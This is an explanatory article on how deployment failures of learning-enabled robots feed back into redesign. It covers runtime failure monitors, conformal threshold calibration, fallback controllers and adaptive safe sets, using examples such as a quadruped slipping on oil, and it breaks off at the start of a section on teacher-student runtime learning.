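# Feeding deployment discoveries back into the design of safe learning-enabled robots

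## The cycle of design, deployment and redesign

A learning-enabled system is a robot or vehicle in which at least one component that affects its behaviour is trained on data instead of built from hand-written rules. That component may be a pedestrian detector, a model of how the machine's motors respond, or the whole policy, which is the rule (usually a neural network) that maps what the robot observes to what it does. Offline design is all the training, simulation, verification and testing that engineers do before a version goes into use. Online deployment is the period when that version operates in the real world. No design team foresees everything, so deployment reveals dangers that the design left out, and the team wants its next version to handle them. There is still no general way to know that the next version is safer than the one it replaces.

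### One oil patch, once round

An imaginary four-legged robot inspects a factory at night. Its designers trained version k of its policy, π_k, in a physics simulator. They varied the height of the steps, the roughness of the ground and the load on the robot's back, but gave every floor the grip of dry concrete. One night a machine leaks oil and the robot steps in it.

The robot's foot slides. A runtime monitor, which signals when the robot's behaviour may no longer be reliable, detects a difference between the commanded and measured leg motion. A fallback, which is a simpler and trusted behaviour, takes over, and the robot lowers its body and stops. It also stores and uploads the data from the seconds around the slip. Engineers pick that log out of weeks of uneventful walking and replay the same motor commands in the simulator, where the robot keeps walking normally. This suggests that the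 simulated floor is inaccurate, so they measure the grip of oily concrete, add slippery patches to the simulator and retrain the policy offline to produce a candidate for version k+1.

Engineers then test the candidate on oil and also on stairs, gravel and dry floor. If the new policy has learned short, shuffling steps to handle oil, the robot may now catch its toes on a stair that it climbed under the old policy. Engineers call this a safety regression, meaning a situation that the old version handled safely and the new one does not. The release gate is the set of tests and decisions that a new version must pass before it is deployed to the fleet. If the candidate passes, it replaces π_k and the cycle starts again.

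Boston Dynamics follows this cycle with its quadruped Spot. The company's *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes a customer site where Spot has to step over the edge of a liquid container onto a floor that may be wet or greasy. Engineers train Spot's policy on more than a million simulations with random stair sizes, roughness and friction, then run it on an internal test fleet that walks over 2,000 hours a week. When a robot falls and the engineers can reproduce the fall in simulation, they add it to the training set or the evaluation set. If the simulator doesn't model the cause of a fall, someone has to work out what is missing and build it before the fall can be added.

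### Known and unknown unknowns

A known unknown is an uncertainty that the designers have identified and can model, such as floor friction within a stated range. An unknown unknown is a source of danger that they did not represent in data, models or tests.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a component's training data and those it meets in use, which is not quite the same as either of these. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes several forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not. For example, a delivery drone whose vision model was trained on daytime images may fly at night. In concept shift, the relationship between input and output changes. The drone's motors may wear, for instance, so that the same command gradually produces a different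 motion. Designers can anticipate both. A model can also fail without any shift, on an input so rare that its finite training set hardly contained it.

How rare or strange a danger seems is also a poor guide to whether it is an unknown unknown. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a small quadruped in simulation with friction coefficients from 0.05, which is nearly frictionless, to 4.5. With its feet wrapped in plastic, the robot then crossed an oil-covered plastic sheet successfully in 90% of runs. Few robots will ever meet such a floor, but this design accounted for slipperiness. A second network used the last half-second of movement to estimate how the surroundings were affecting the robot, and its estimate changed as the feet began to slide. Stairs are far more common, but the robot had not encountered any in training. It succeeded in 70% of trials going down steps on a hiking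 trail.

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes an illustrative fleet of robots whose attempts to open kitchen drawers keep stalling at one site. The robots grasp the drawers correctly, but the real drawers have a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated drawer lacks.

Designers can also know about a hazard but set the wrong limits for it. In the experiments of *DiffContact* (2026), a 45-kilogram quadruped that had trained on friction coefficients between 0.4 and 1.0 walked over a surface coated with boric acid, where the measured coefficient was about 0.25. Its feet slid and its body rolled and pitched, but it recovered and kept walking, so a robot can leave its assumed range without failing. *Walking on Roofs* (2026) reports the opposite error, a limit set too high. Friction measurements suggested that a quadruped could manage inclines above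 48 degrees. (A block stays put until the tangent of the slope exceeds the coefficient of friction, which would make the coefficient about 1.1.) The robot failed on much gentler slopes. Its controller did not adjust its balance to the incline, so its feet pushed sideways harder than the grip allowed, and most slips happened at discrete features of the roof. Slope and friction were both on the list of hazards, but the rule used to turn them into a limit was wrong.

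The distinction therefore depends on the version of the design. Once the factory team models oil, oil is a known unknown for π_(k+1). The distinction also affects the repair. A range that is too narrow can be widened, but no parameter values will fix a simulator that lacks the mechanism, as *Physical AI* points out for twisting cables and soft gripper pads. Anyone reading a field report should ask early on whether the design omitted the hazard, gave it the wrong bounds, or had the right bounds and a policy that failed anyway.

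### The Pennsylvania and Berkeley project

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, invited research proposals on this kind of problem. The call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), notes that the usual evaluation of machine learning on a fixed test set gives only limited assurance once a system meets unprecedented conditions. Applicants had to state the assumptions about the environment under which their safety claims would hold. NSF's Michael Littman told Federal News Network that the question was how software can stay safe while it keeps adapting to new data. NSF funded 11 projects with $10.9 million. One of them, led by Nikolai Matni and George Pappas at the University of Pennsylvania and Benjamin Recht at Berkeley, studies the cycle of design, deployment and redesign.

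Matni told Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, that his team uses "end-to-end safety" for the process that runs from design through deployment, although the phrase often means a guarantee for a whole machine and not just its separate components. The process has an offline and an online phase. Offline, the team handles known unknowns by randomising the training environments, or by searching for the worst conditions it expects and making the system robust to them. Online, the robot should recognise when it is outside anything it trained on, and then balance staying safe against finding out more, so that the team can use what it found in the next offline phase. Matni wants a theory of which data deserve attention, because a quadruped learns very little about safety from hours of walking on flat ground but a lot from one slip on water or oil, and nobody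 can yet quantify the difference.

What it means to design for a known unknown is easiest to see in a simple mathematical setting, which Matni, Pappas and Recht, in project slides from March 2025, lay out. Let θ stand for the physical quantities that the designers do not know exactly, and let J(π, θ) be the cost that policy π runs up in a world with those values. From data, the designers get an estimate θ̂ and a set G of values that remain plausible. They can then choose the policy that minimises

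- J(π, θ̂), the cost at the best estimate, which performs well if the estimate is good and is unreliable when data are few;
- the largest J(π, θ) over G, which is reliable but overcautious;
- the average of J(π, θ) over G, which engineers call domain randomisation, and which in this setting is both reliable with few data and efficient.

All of these require θ to include a parameter for whatever goes wrong. If the model treats the floor's grip as a constant, no value of θ can represent oil on the floor, and averaging over a larger G will not change that.

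GRASP Lab's abstract, *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, lists a mathematical guarantee of end-to-end safety for the whole process among the expected results. This is the project's central promise, and it is ambitious. The abstract offers safety against known unknowns at the design stage, and against unknown unknowns during deployment "when possible". That qualifier is important because a proof needs a model of what can happen, and an unknown unknown is what the model leaves out. The 2025 slides include the question "Are meaningful safety guarantees even possible?" The five papers they list cover parts of the loop, including domain randomisation for linear systems and methods for putting error bounds on predictions, but none gives a guarantee for the full loop.

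Matni is still optimistic about the long run. He told Mallon that if the team repeats the cycle often enough, it will eventually have the data to "characterize even the unknown unknowns". He also said "I'm okay with losing a few robots" along the way. That seems reasonable for a research quadruped in a search-and-rescue trial, but an operator of driverless cars can't accept such losses. In either case, it is an open question whether repetition ever exhausts the unknowns.

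### Three timescales

Sinha and colleagues divide the problem by timescale into real-time decisions, episodes and the data lifecycle. When an inspection robot slips on oil, the slip happens in a fraction of a second, the inspection round goes on for another hour, and the new version arrives weeks or months later.

An operating robot still has to do something when its monitor signals that a learned component is unreliable, so engineers must design the monitor and the fallback together. They also have to judge an error by its effect on the whole robot. A drone will probably come to no harm if it fails to detect an unfamiliar bird far away, but it will crash if it misses a nearby tree. The fallback can also be hazardous, for instance if a drone with failing sensors lands on a busy road.

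A robot's errors tend to cluster within an episode, such as one delivery or inspection round. A vision model typically trains on shuffled images from many trips in all weathers, but a car usually encounters only one kind of weather on a given trip. A mistake that looks sporadic in the test set can therefore recur for the whole journey. The robot has some control over this; for example, a drone can avoid aggressive manoeuvres in places where its model of its own flight is based on little data.

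The data lifecycle is the slow loop of deployment, evaluation, retraining and redeployment. Sinha and colleagues warn against simply adding all the field data to the training set. Extremely rare failures may still be too rare in the enlarged set to change the model, and the model may still learn accidental correlations. Saving only the moments around a failure is not enough either, because in a reliable system the whole robot very rarely fails, even though its components often err. Most of the useful evidence is therefore in errors that did no damage.

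### One turn in notation

*Physical AI* writes one turn of the slow loop in four lines, which, lightly simplified, are these:

```
B_k            =  Collect(π_k, A_k)
D_(k+1)        =  D_k ∪ Curate(B_k)
(π′, W_(k+1))  =  TrainAndCalibrate(D_(k+1), W_k)
π_(k+1)        =  Accept(π′, π_k; E)
```

The fleet runs the current policy π_k and returns a batch of data B_k under a collection plan A_k, which might have each robot upload every slip and a small sample of ordinary walking. Engineers check and label the batch and add it to the accumulated data D_k. They use the enlarged dataset to train a candidate policy π′ and recalibrate the simulator W_k, since the oil patch revealed errors in both the current policy and the simulator. They then compare π′ with π_k on E, a set of evaluation conditions never used in training. If the candidate does better, it becomes π_(k+1); otherwise the fleet keeps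 π_k.

Accept, the last of the four steps, is the hard one. Mistakes in the other three can waste months, but a sound decision at Accept still keeps a bad policy away from people. If a bad policy is accepted, only the next round of accidents will reveal the mistake.

Field failures are few, and each one added to the evaluation set E leaves one fewer to learn from. A recording of a slip can help to train the policy, calibrate the simulator or test the result, but the team cannot fit something to it and then use it as an independent check on that fit. Each time the team keeps the candidate that scored best on E, it also selects slightly for the peculiarities of E, so after many rounds a good score is weaker evidence of good performance than it was at the start. *Physical AI* recommends refreshing the set from time to time and holding back a final one for reporting.

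A new policy also encounters situations that earlier versions did not, while the data in D_k and much of the simulator's calibration reflect how those earlier versions moved. The candidate may therefore be least tested where it differs most from π_k. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that gathers data on other aircraft while flying slowly and cautiously, then uses the resulting model to fly fast. The other aircraft then react in ways the model never covered.

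If Accept compares averages, a household robot can count as better because it loads dishwashers more reliably, even if it sweeps worse and its owner mostly wants the floor swept. Boston Dynamics addresses this by checking that a new policy performs better in the scenarios it was meant to improve and no worse in hundreds of others. But those scenarios are limited to ones that somebody thought of or in which an earlier robot fell over. E is itself a product of offline design and has the same blind spots.

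That leaves trials in the real world, where failures are too rare to compare versions quickly. Before it had a learned policy, Spot went hundreds of hours between falls on average. If the figure were 400 hours, a test fleet that walks 2,000 hours a week would record about five falls a week, and a version that falls 20% less often would record about four. Chance alone typically moves the weekly count by about two in either direction. Each version would need about 36 weeks on the test fleet before the expected difference between them reached twice its standard error. The injuries that a release decision most needs to rule out are much rarer than falls, so a difference in injury rates would take even longer to detect.

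## Detecting what the design did not foresee

Engineers can use a field failure to improve the next version only if they find out about it. A fleet that walks thousands of hours a week records far more than they can watch, so they rely on runtime monitors to flag the parts worth reviewing. Ideally, a monitor would compare the robot's action with the correct one, but nobody supplies the correct action while the robot is working. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, reports that engineers usually monitor a proxy instead, such as a change in the input data.

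Engineers build a monitor by choosing a signal, converting it into a numerical score at each moment, and setting a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. The signal limits which dangers the monitor can detect, while the threshold determines how many of those trigger an alarm and how often the robot stops unnecessarily.

### Five kinds of signal

An input unlike the training data is the most obvious sign of a danger nobody foresaw. Engineers can compress and store every training image, then measure how far each new image is from the nearest stored one. Alternatively, they can fit a probability model to the training data and flag improbable inputs. Neither method needs recordings of failures, so both can react to hazards that have never occurred.

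Most new things are harmless. A new poster on the factory wall is as unfamiliar to a robot as a puddle, but it poses no danger. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) tried an alarm for a simulated drone that measured only the distance from earlier safe flights. It performed poorly because many safe flights started somewhere new. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that recent policies often cope with brief novelty, so its detector adds up unfamiliarity over a sliding window of time.

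Familiar-looking inputs can also be dangerous. For example, concrete covered in a thin film of clear oil may look dry. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that a model usually gets even some of its training examples wrong, and a novelty detector is not designed to flag those. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's wrong outputs. In its experiments, very good scores for detecting novelty could give a false impression of safety, and choosing a monitor by those scores did not yield the one that caught errors best.

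Disagreement among models is a second signal. Engineers train several copies of a policy, or draw several actions from one policy, and measure the spread. The copies tend to agree where the data were plentiful. They also agree where they all lack the same data, so five policies trained only on dry floors may all agree to step onto oil. Disagreement can also be harmless, since there is often more than one good way to do a task. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, found that monitors of this type raised many false alarms when a robot arm was about to grasp or release an object.

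The monitor on the factory quadruped used a third signal, the gap between predicted and observed outcomes, which it measured by comparing commanded and actual leg motion. This gap can reveal a physical change that cameras miss, whatever the cause, but only after the foot has started to slide. It gives no warning of a child about to run into the robot's path.

A related method compares successive plans. Many policies for robot arms plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and plan again. If the new plan differs sharply from the old one for the same moments, the situation has probably not developed as expected. *ActProbe* (2026) combines this difference with the size of the planned movements, and reports that alarms were raised before a failure was recognisable on video. But a policy can also follow a bad plan consistently. In *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detectors for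 robot arms, some arms missed their grasp and went on to "place" an object they were not holding.

Engineers can also train a failure predictor on recordings of successes and failures. It learns to ignore harmless novelty and detect subtle signs of failure, but it needs examples of failure and may not recognise kinds that are missing from the recordings.

Human interventions are a fifth signal. When a supervisor takes the controls or presses stop, the moment just before becomes an example of danger. This is useful where nobody can write down what "safe" means, for example when deciding how fast a drone may fly near people. However, the examples reflect that supervisor's caution and blind spots, so they leave out hazards the supervisor can't see, such as spilled oil.

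### Two tests on robot arms

*SAFE* compared several of these signals on vision-language-action models, policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Its own detector is a small learned predictor that takes the policy's internal activations as input. When a policy is failing, its activations tend to fall in the same region whatever the task, so a predictor trained on some tasks may work on others. The simulated tests covered four combinations of policy and benchmark, and kept some tasks out of the detector's training. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, where random scores would give 50.

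| Signal (best variant on new tasks) | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's uncertainty about its own output | 55.8 | 61.6 |
| Disagreement among ten sampled actions | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| Consistency of successive plans | 74.2 | 73.7 |
| Distance from stored successes and failures | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| Learned failure predictor | 81.4 | 78.0 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first and third leave out policies to which the method does not apply. The learned predictor has a modest advantage, and only on new tasks. On one of the four combinations, disagreement between sampled gripper movements did slightly better. The learned predictor added less than a millisecond, whereas drawing ten actions instead of one took one policy about 1.5 times as long and another more than twice as long.

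In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built FAIL-Detect, a failure detector trained only on successes. They tested several scores on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and wiped up a spill. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures use the best score in each case, which a team could not have picked in advance. The score that was most often the best came from a probability model of the robot's observations.

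A detector with 75% balanced accuracy is useful for sorting logs but is a weak basis for safety. The same is true of a detector that reacts late. An alarm that sounds after the arm has dropped a glass can't save it, but still alerts an engineer to the recording.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose a team has 19 recordings of failures and a monitor that gives higher scores to greater danger. The team fixed the scoring method before looking at the recordings. It sets the alarm threshold at the lowest of the 19 scores, so every recorded failure would have triggered the alarm. The monitor will miss the next failure only if that failure scores lower than all 19. If the new failure comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it ranks lowest with probability 1/20. Ties can only reduce that figure, so the monitor misses a new failure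 with probability at most 5%.

This method, called conformal calibration, assumes only that the failures are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 20 failures is equally likely. The scores can follow any distribution. With N recorded failures, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/(N+1), so a guarantee of 1% requires at least 99 recorded failures.

Feldman and colleagues proved a version of the result in which the score is the distance to the nearest recorded failure. This version uses the same recordings to define the score and set the threshold, which helps when failures are scarce. Their simulated drone had crashed into obstacles missing from its map in 52% of flights. With 25 recorded crashes and a permitted miss rate of 20%, none of 50 new flights ended in a collision, although the alarm went off often.

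The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 failures the team might have collected, but the team has only one set. If the failures are independent, the chance that the team's alarm misses more than 5% of future failures is 0.95^19, or about 38%. The team needs 59 failures to bring that chance below 5%.

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) warn that the guarantee covers each dangerous event individually, so a fleet's misses may come in clusters. Clustering hardly matters to a driver who faces one such event in a lifetime, but a factory operator may have ten robots crossing the same oil leak, and a monitor that misses the first slip will probably miss the other nine. Luo and colleagues found little clustering in two driving datasets, but operators should check for it in their own data.

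The argument holds even if the score is uninformative. An alarm based on a random number would still catch 95% of failures on average, because it would go off in 95% of all episodes, including safe ones. Calibration sets the miss rate, and a better score reduces the number of false alarms at that rate.

*SAFE*, FAIL-Detect and the more recent *FailureSpot* (2026) calibrate in the opposite direction. They set the threshold from successful runs, which limits how often a success triggers an alarm but guarantees nothing about missed failures. A monitor's reported 95% guarantee may therefore cover either false alarms or missed failures, depending on how the monitor was calibrated.

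### When the next failure is of a new kind

Suppose the 19 recordings all show the quadruped tripping on stairs or gravel, and the next failure is its first slip on oil. This failure comes from a different source, so we have no reason to expect its score to be equally likely to take any of the 20 places. If the score responds to sudden jolts and a slip is smooth, oil slips may always rank lowest. The calculated miss rate would still be 5%, but the monitor would miss every oil slip, even with another thousand recorded trips.

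The guarantee therefore does not cover unknown unknowns. The monitor may still catch one if the signal responds to it. The team can test this for hazards it thinks of staging, but it has no estimate of how often the monitor would catch the others.

Experiments show calibration breaking down under much milder changes. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) trained and calibrated the *SAFE* detector on ordinary runs of a real robot arm, then tested it with new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions. On one policy, the detector's F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught, averaged 0.41 over nine threshold settings. Calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73, the minimum for any detector that catches every failure, so this one must have been missing some.

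Rajaprakash and colleagues then added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. The score rose to 0.54, still worse than always guessing failure. On a second policy it rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always guessing failure. Each policy had only a few dozen calibration runs. The method helps only with changes that resemble the added ones, and its designers acknowledge that it does not restore exchangeability.

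Xu and colleagues saw the opposite error when they set thresholds in familiar conditions and then gave the real robot a crumpled towel or one of a new colour. Most of their detectors flagged most runs, including successful ones. Some of those successes were slow and jerky, so the alarms had some justification. Thresholds set from successful runs in the changed conditions worked better, but a team can collect such runs only after it has noticed the change.

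### False alarms when danger is rare

Now suppose the guarantee holds, one episode in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor misses 5% of dangerous episodes and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe ones. In a million episodes, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 dangerous ones. It also raises 9,999 false alarms among the 999,900 safe episodes, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

The monitor in this example is much better than the detectors for robot arms above, but most of its alarms are still false because the danger is rare. The share of false alarms rises as the robot gets safer. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 safe episodes. Until then, people who check the alarms will learn to expect nothing, and a robot that makes an emergency stop at every alarm will stop about a hundred times for each real danger.

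Some studies count false alarms per episode and others per video frame, so their rates are not directly comparable. A 1% rate per frame can mean several false alarms in every episode.

### Retraining the monitor

A monitor becomes more outdated with each policy release. The 19 failures in the example came from π_k. Its successor, π_(k+1), moves and fails differently, so strictly speaking the team must collect new failures before the 5% figure applies again.

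Liu and colleagues dealt with this in 2023 by retraining the policy and the monitor together. In the first of three rounds, a person watched a robot arm throughout and took over when needed. The monitor learned from the moments just before each takeover. It also used a learned model of the arm's movements to predict 200 possible futures, ten steps ahead, and alerted the person if these futures looked unfamiliar or likely to fail. In later rounds the person watched only when alerted. After each round the team retrained everything on all the data so far. On a real gear-assembly task, the arm and the person together succeeded in 80% of attempts in the second round and 83% in the third, against 62% and 70% for an earlier method. These figures don't measure how good the policy was on its own.

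*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) improves the monitor in simulation and leaves the driving software unchanged. The monitor reads the messages passed between the parts of Baidu's Apollo driving system, which cover the objects detected, their predicted movements, the planned path, and steering and braking. It uses the last ten frames to estimate the risk of a collision within three seconds. A search program varies the traffic, focusing on situations where the monitor's estimates were wrong but also trying new ones. EvoEye retrains the monitor after every ten simulated drives, for five rounds.

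In a highway test with vehicles cutting in, the first monitor caught 47% of the frames that preceded a collision, with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate on safe frames. After five rounds of retraining, it caught 54%, and F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.33. That gain is about the size of the typical variation between training runs of the first monitor. Retraining on randomly chosen drives instead raised F1 to 0.31, so much of the improvement came from having more data. At an unprotected intersection, where the first monitor was already much better, F1 stayed at 0.65.

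Cheng and colleagues report a larger gain on a "hard set" of highway collisions, from 0.37 to 0.52. They built this set from collisions the first monitor had failed to flag, so almost any second monitor would look better on it. The fairer comparison is with the monitor retrained on random drives, which scored 0.41 on the same set, so the targeted search does seem to find useful cases.

The highway test also shows how a low base rate makes most alarms false. Only 2.7% of frames were unsafe, and about one in five flagged frames was a real warning. If one frame in 10,000 were unsafe, only about one in a thousand of the same monitor's alarms would be real. One remedy is to wait for several warnings in a row, but the monitor then misses more collisions. The first monitor flagged 81% of highway collisions when a single warning was enough and 35% when it needed ten in a row.

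*EvoEye* can learn from its misses because the simulator records every collision, whether or not the monitor reacted. A real-world fleet has no such record. The simulator also contains only the hazards somebody built into it, so the search can find blind spots in the monitor but cannot discover hazards missing from the simulator, such as oil on the floor.

### Failures without an alarm

If engineers look only at flagged episodes, they never diagnose the failures that the monitor cannot detect or add them to the training data, so the next monitor cannot learn from them. The logs also make the monitor look better than it is, because they omit its misses. The later rounds of Liu and colleagues' procedure carry this risk because the person watches only when the monitor alerts them, and so can take over only in those cases.

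One remedy is to audit a random sample of the episodes that raised no alarm, because engineers who choose the episodes themselves will tend to pick ones they already suspect. The robots also have to keep complete recordings of some periods without alarms, since a log that stores only the seconds around an alarm leaves nothing to audit.

Audits work well for common blind spots. If the monitor misses a hazard that occurs in one unflagged episode in 1,000, a review of 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged episodes has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If careful reviewers find nothing in those 3,000, they can be fairly confident that silent failures are rarer than about one in 1,000, but that is weak reassurance where a failure could kill someone. In the earlier example, the monitor misses five dangerous episodes in a million, so reviewers would have to review about 200,000 unflagged episodes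 to expect to find one.

An audit also depends on what the sensors recorded. A cyclist who swerves to avoid a delivery robot and falls over behind it may not appear in the robot's data. The operator will then hear of the accident only from the cyclist, a bystander or the police. The operator therefore needs a way for outsiders to report what they saw, and someone to match each report to the robot's log, even when the log shows no alarm.

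## Keeping the robot safe while it learns

When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot may have only a fraction of a second to react, and nobody has diagnosed the problem yet. The designers therefore have to decide in advance how the robot will respond. It can stop, slow down, switch to a more elaborate fallback, ask a person for help, or adapt.

Stopping works for the factory quadruped on a level floor because it can lie down and stay there. A drone that has lost track of its position can't simply stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash.

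Slowing down gives the robot more time and shortens its stopping distance. A vehicle that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so halving the speed cuts the distance to a quarter. But b is lower on oil, and the vehicle may have no estimate of how much lower.

Asking a person for help is useful only if the robot can wait safely for the answer. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 100 metres in the five seconds a remote supervisor might need to understand the scene. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) criticise the assumption in earlier designs that a hand-off to a human is safe. The robot still needs a fallback until the person takes over.

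Adapting lets the robot keep working, and it is the only one of these responses that can make the robot itself better at handling the hazard. But it also changes the robot's behaviour before engineers have tested the change.

### A fallback that is always within reach

Sinha and colleagues designed a controller that always keeps a safe fallback available, so the robot doesn't have to look for one after the alarm. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again with new measurements.

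The designers first have to find a recovery set, which is a set of states where the robot can stay safe indefinitely without the learned component. For a delivery drone with a learned vision system, this could be every state in which the drone is standing in a field with its motors off. At each time step, the controller then works as follows:

1. It takes the vision system's estimate of where the robot is, and separate readings from simpler sensors that it can trust, such as a speed sensor.
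2. It computes a main plan, which pursues the task, and a fallback plan, which uses only the trusted sensors. The fallback plan must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, for any disturbance and any vision error within stated limits. Both plans must begin with the same action.
3. If there is no alarm, the robot carries out that first action and the controller plans again.
4. If there is an alarm, the robot follows the rest of the previous fallback plan and then stays in the recovery set.

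Both plans start with the same action because the alarm may come one step later. By then the robot has already taken the first step of the fallback plan, so the rest of that plan is still valid.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road without landing on it. The controller first kept a landing on the near side within reach. The drone slowed down and crossed only when the controller had found a fallback plan that reached the far side. A comparison controller looked for a landing place only after its vision failed, and its drone crashed onto the road. These drone simulations used a perfect monitor.

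With a real monitor, safety also depends on how often it misses a vision error that exceeds the limit. Sinha and colleagues set its alarm threshold by conformal calibration, the method that uses the ranking of past failures. Successive images from one run are too similar to count as separate examples, so they take only one moment from each run, the first at which the error exceeds the limit. If N calibration runs contain such a fault, they prove that

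```
P(safe for the whole run)  ≥  1 − δ − 1/(N+1) − TV
```

Here δ is a miss rate the team chooses, and 1/(N+1) accounts for having only N examples. With 19 faults that term is 5%, so a team that accepts a total risk of 10% would set δ to 5%. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the faults in deployment differ from those in the calibration runs. It is zero if the team collects the calibration runs with the same controller in the same mix of environments, using a supervisor that knows the true error. If the environment has changed, the team has no general way to put a useful limit on TV.

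The team tested the whole method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. Its vision network had trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but the tests included rain and snow. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The team calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. With the permitted risk set at 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that braked would otherwise have left it. However, leaving the runway was the only danger in the test, so a stopped aircraft counted as safe even though a real one could block other traffic.

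This design can handle any vision error that the monitor catches, however strange. But its designers must know how the robot moves, how strong the disturbances can be and which sensors will keep working, so it can't handle a surprise that undermines the fallback itself. When the factory quadruped steps in oil, its cameras may work perfectly, but it no longer moves as the planner's model predicts. On a ramp, it might keep sliding after it lies down. The framework also has no rule for returning to normal operation after an alarm, so someone has to decide when the robot may continue.

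### Safe sets that change with experience

One cautious form of online adaptation begins with pessimistic assumptions and relaxes them as the robot takes measurements. It relies on a safe set, which contains every state from which the robot can still avoid danger if it acts well from then on. For example, a quadruped walking towards a stairwell is in the safe set as long as it can still stop before the edge. A learning controller can try any action while the robot is well inside the set, but a safety controller takes over near the boundary.

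*Safe Learning in Unmanned and Autonomous Systems* (Tomlin, 2017) describes a quadrotor that learned to follow a changing altitude under a safety controller. At first it dropped, and the safety controller stepped in. It soon began to experiment, and after about a minute it could roughly follow the target. In another test, the first model of the quadrotor's motion was wrong in places. The system detected the mismatch and shrank the safe set slightly until it had computed a better model.

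Shrinking the set is a temporary fix. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) points out that the original guarantee no longer holds once the data contradict its assumptions. The smaller set tends to be too cautious, and for most realistic systems, fully computing a new one takes too long to do during operation.

In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai (2020) avoid the full calculation. They first train a safety policy in simulation for many values of an unknown quantity, such as the mass at the end of a robot arm. In operation, the robot keeps a range of plausible values. At each step it simulates the safety policy from its current state for values across that range, and records how close the arm comes to an obstacle in the worst case. If that leaves enough room, the robot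 may take any action; otherwise it follows the safety policy. The robot uses data from each movement to narrow the range.

In one example, a simulated car had to pass an obstacle and reach a goal. A car that relied on its first, slightly wrong estimate of its own speed hit the obstacle. A car that allowed for a wide range of speeds but never updated it swerved too early and missed the goal. Only the car that started with the wide range and then narrowed it did both.

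The results were weaker for more complex machines. Shih and colleagues started simulated robots close to an obstacle and compared the updated safe set with a fixed one based on the first estimate. With the larger of two levels of uncertainty, a two-jointed arm avoided the obstacle in 99.5% of trials, against 85% with the fixed set. A three-jointed arm avoided it in only 39.5%, against 27.5%. Shih and colleagues proved that the estimated safe set is conservative if the true value is one of a finite list of candidates. This guarantee doesn't hold when the value can lie anywhere in a range, and the learned safety policy may also be poor.

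In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) do the hard part of the safety proof offline, so that it still holds as the robot learns. They prove that a rule for overriding unsafe actions is correct for every permitted value of an unknown quantity, and the robot uses its measurements to set limits on that quantity. Suppose a train travelling at 20 metres per second must stop before a certain point. If its brakes are only known to achieve at least 0.5 metres per second squared, it has to start braking 400 metres ahead. Once measurements have raised that minimum to 0.8, it can start braking 250 metres ahead.

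In this scheme, new knowledge may only make the rule more permissive, so learning never reclassifies a safe state as unsafe. This makes sense for a fixed unknown, such as a constant error in the brakes, but it would be dangerous for grip, because a limit learned on dry rails is wrong on wet leaves. Feng and colleagues can also handle quantities that vary along the track. A measurement then becomes less precise as the train moves away from where it was taken, but the designers must specify a limit on how quickly the quantity can change. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025), which expands a safe set directly from recorded motion, needs a similar limit.

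All these methods need a model that includes the right unknown and sets correct limits on its range or rate of change. They can handle a heavier load or weaker brakes than expected. The edge of an oil patch is harder to handle because the robot may lose most of its grip within one time step. If the model treats grip as constant, the robot will wrongly attribute the slip to a quantity the model allows to vary.

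### A verified teacher for a learning policy

In *Runtime Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2025) let a neural-network policy, which they call the student, keep learning on the real robot while a second controller, the teacher, protects it. The teacher is a simple controller derived from physics, and its only job is safety.

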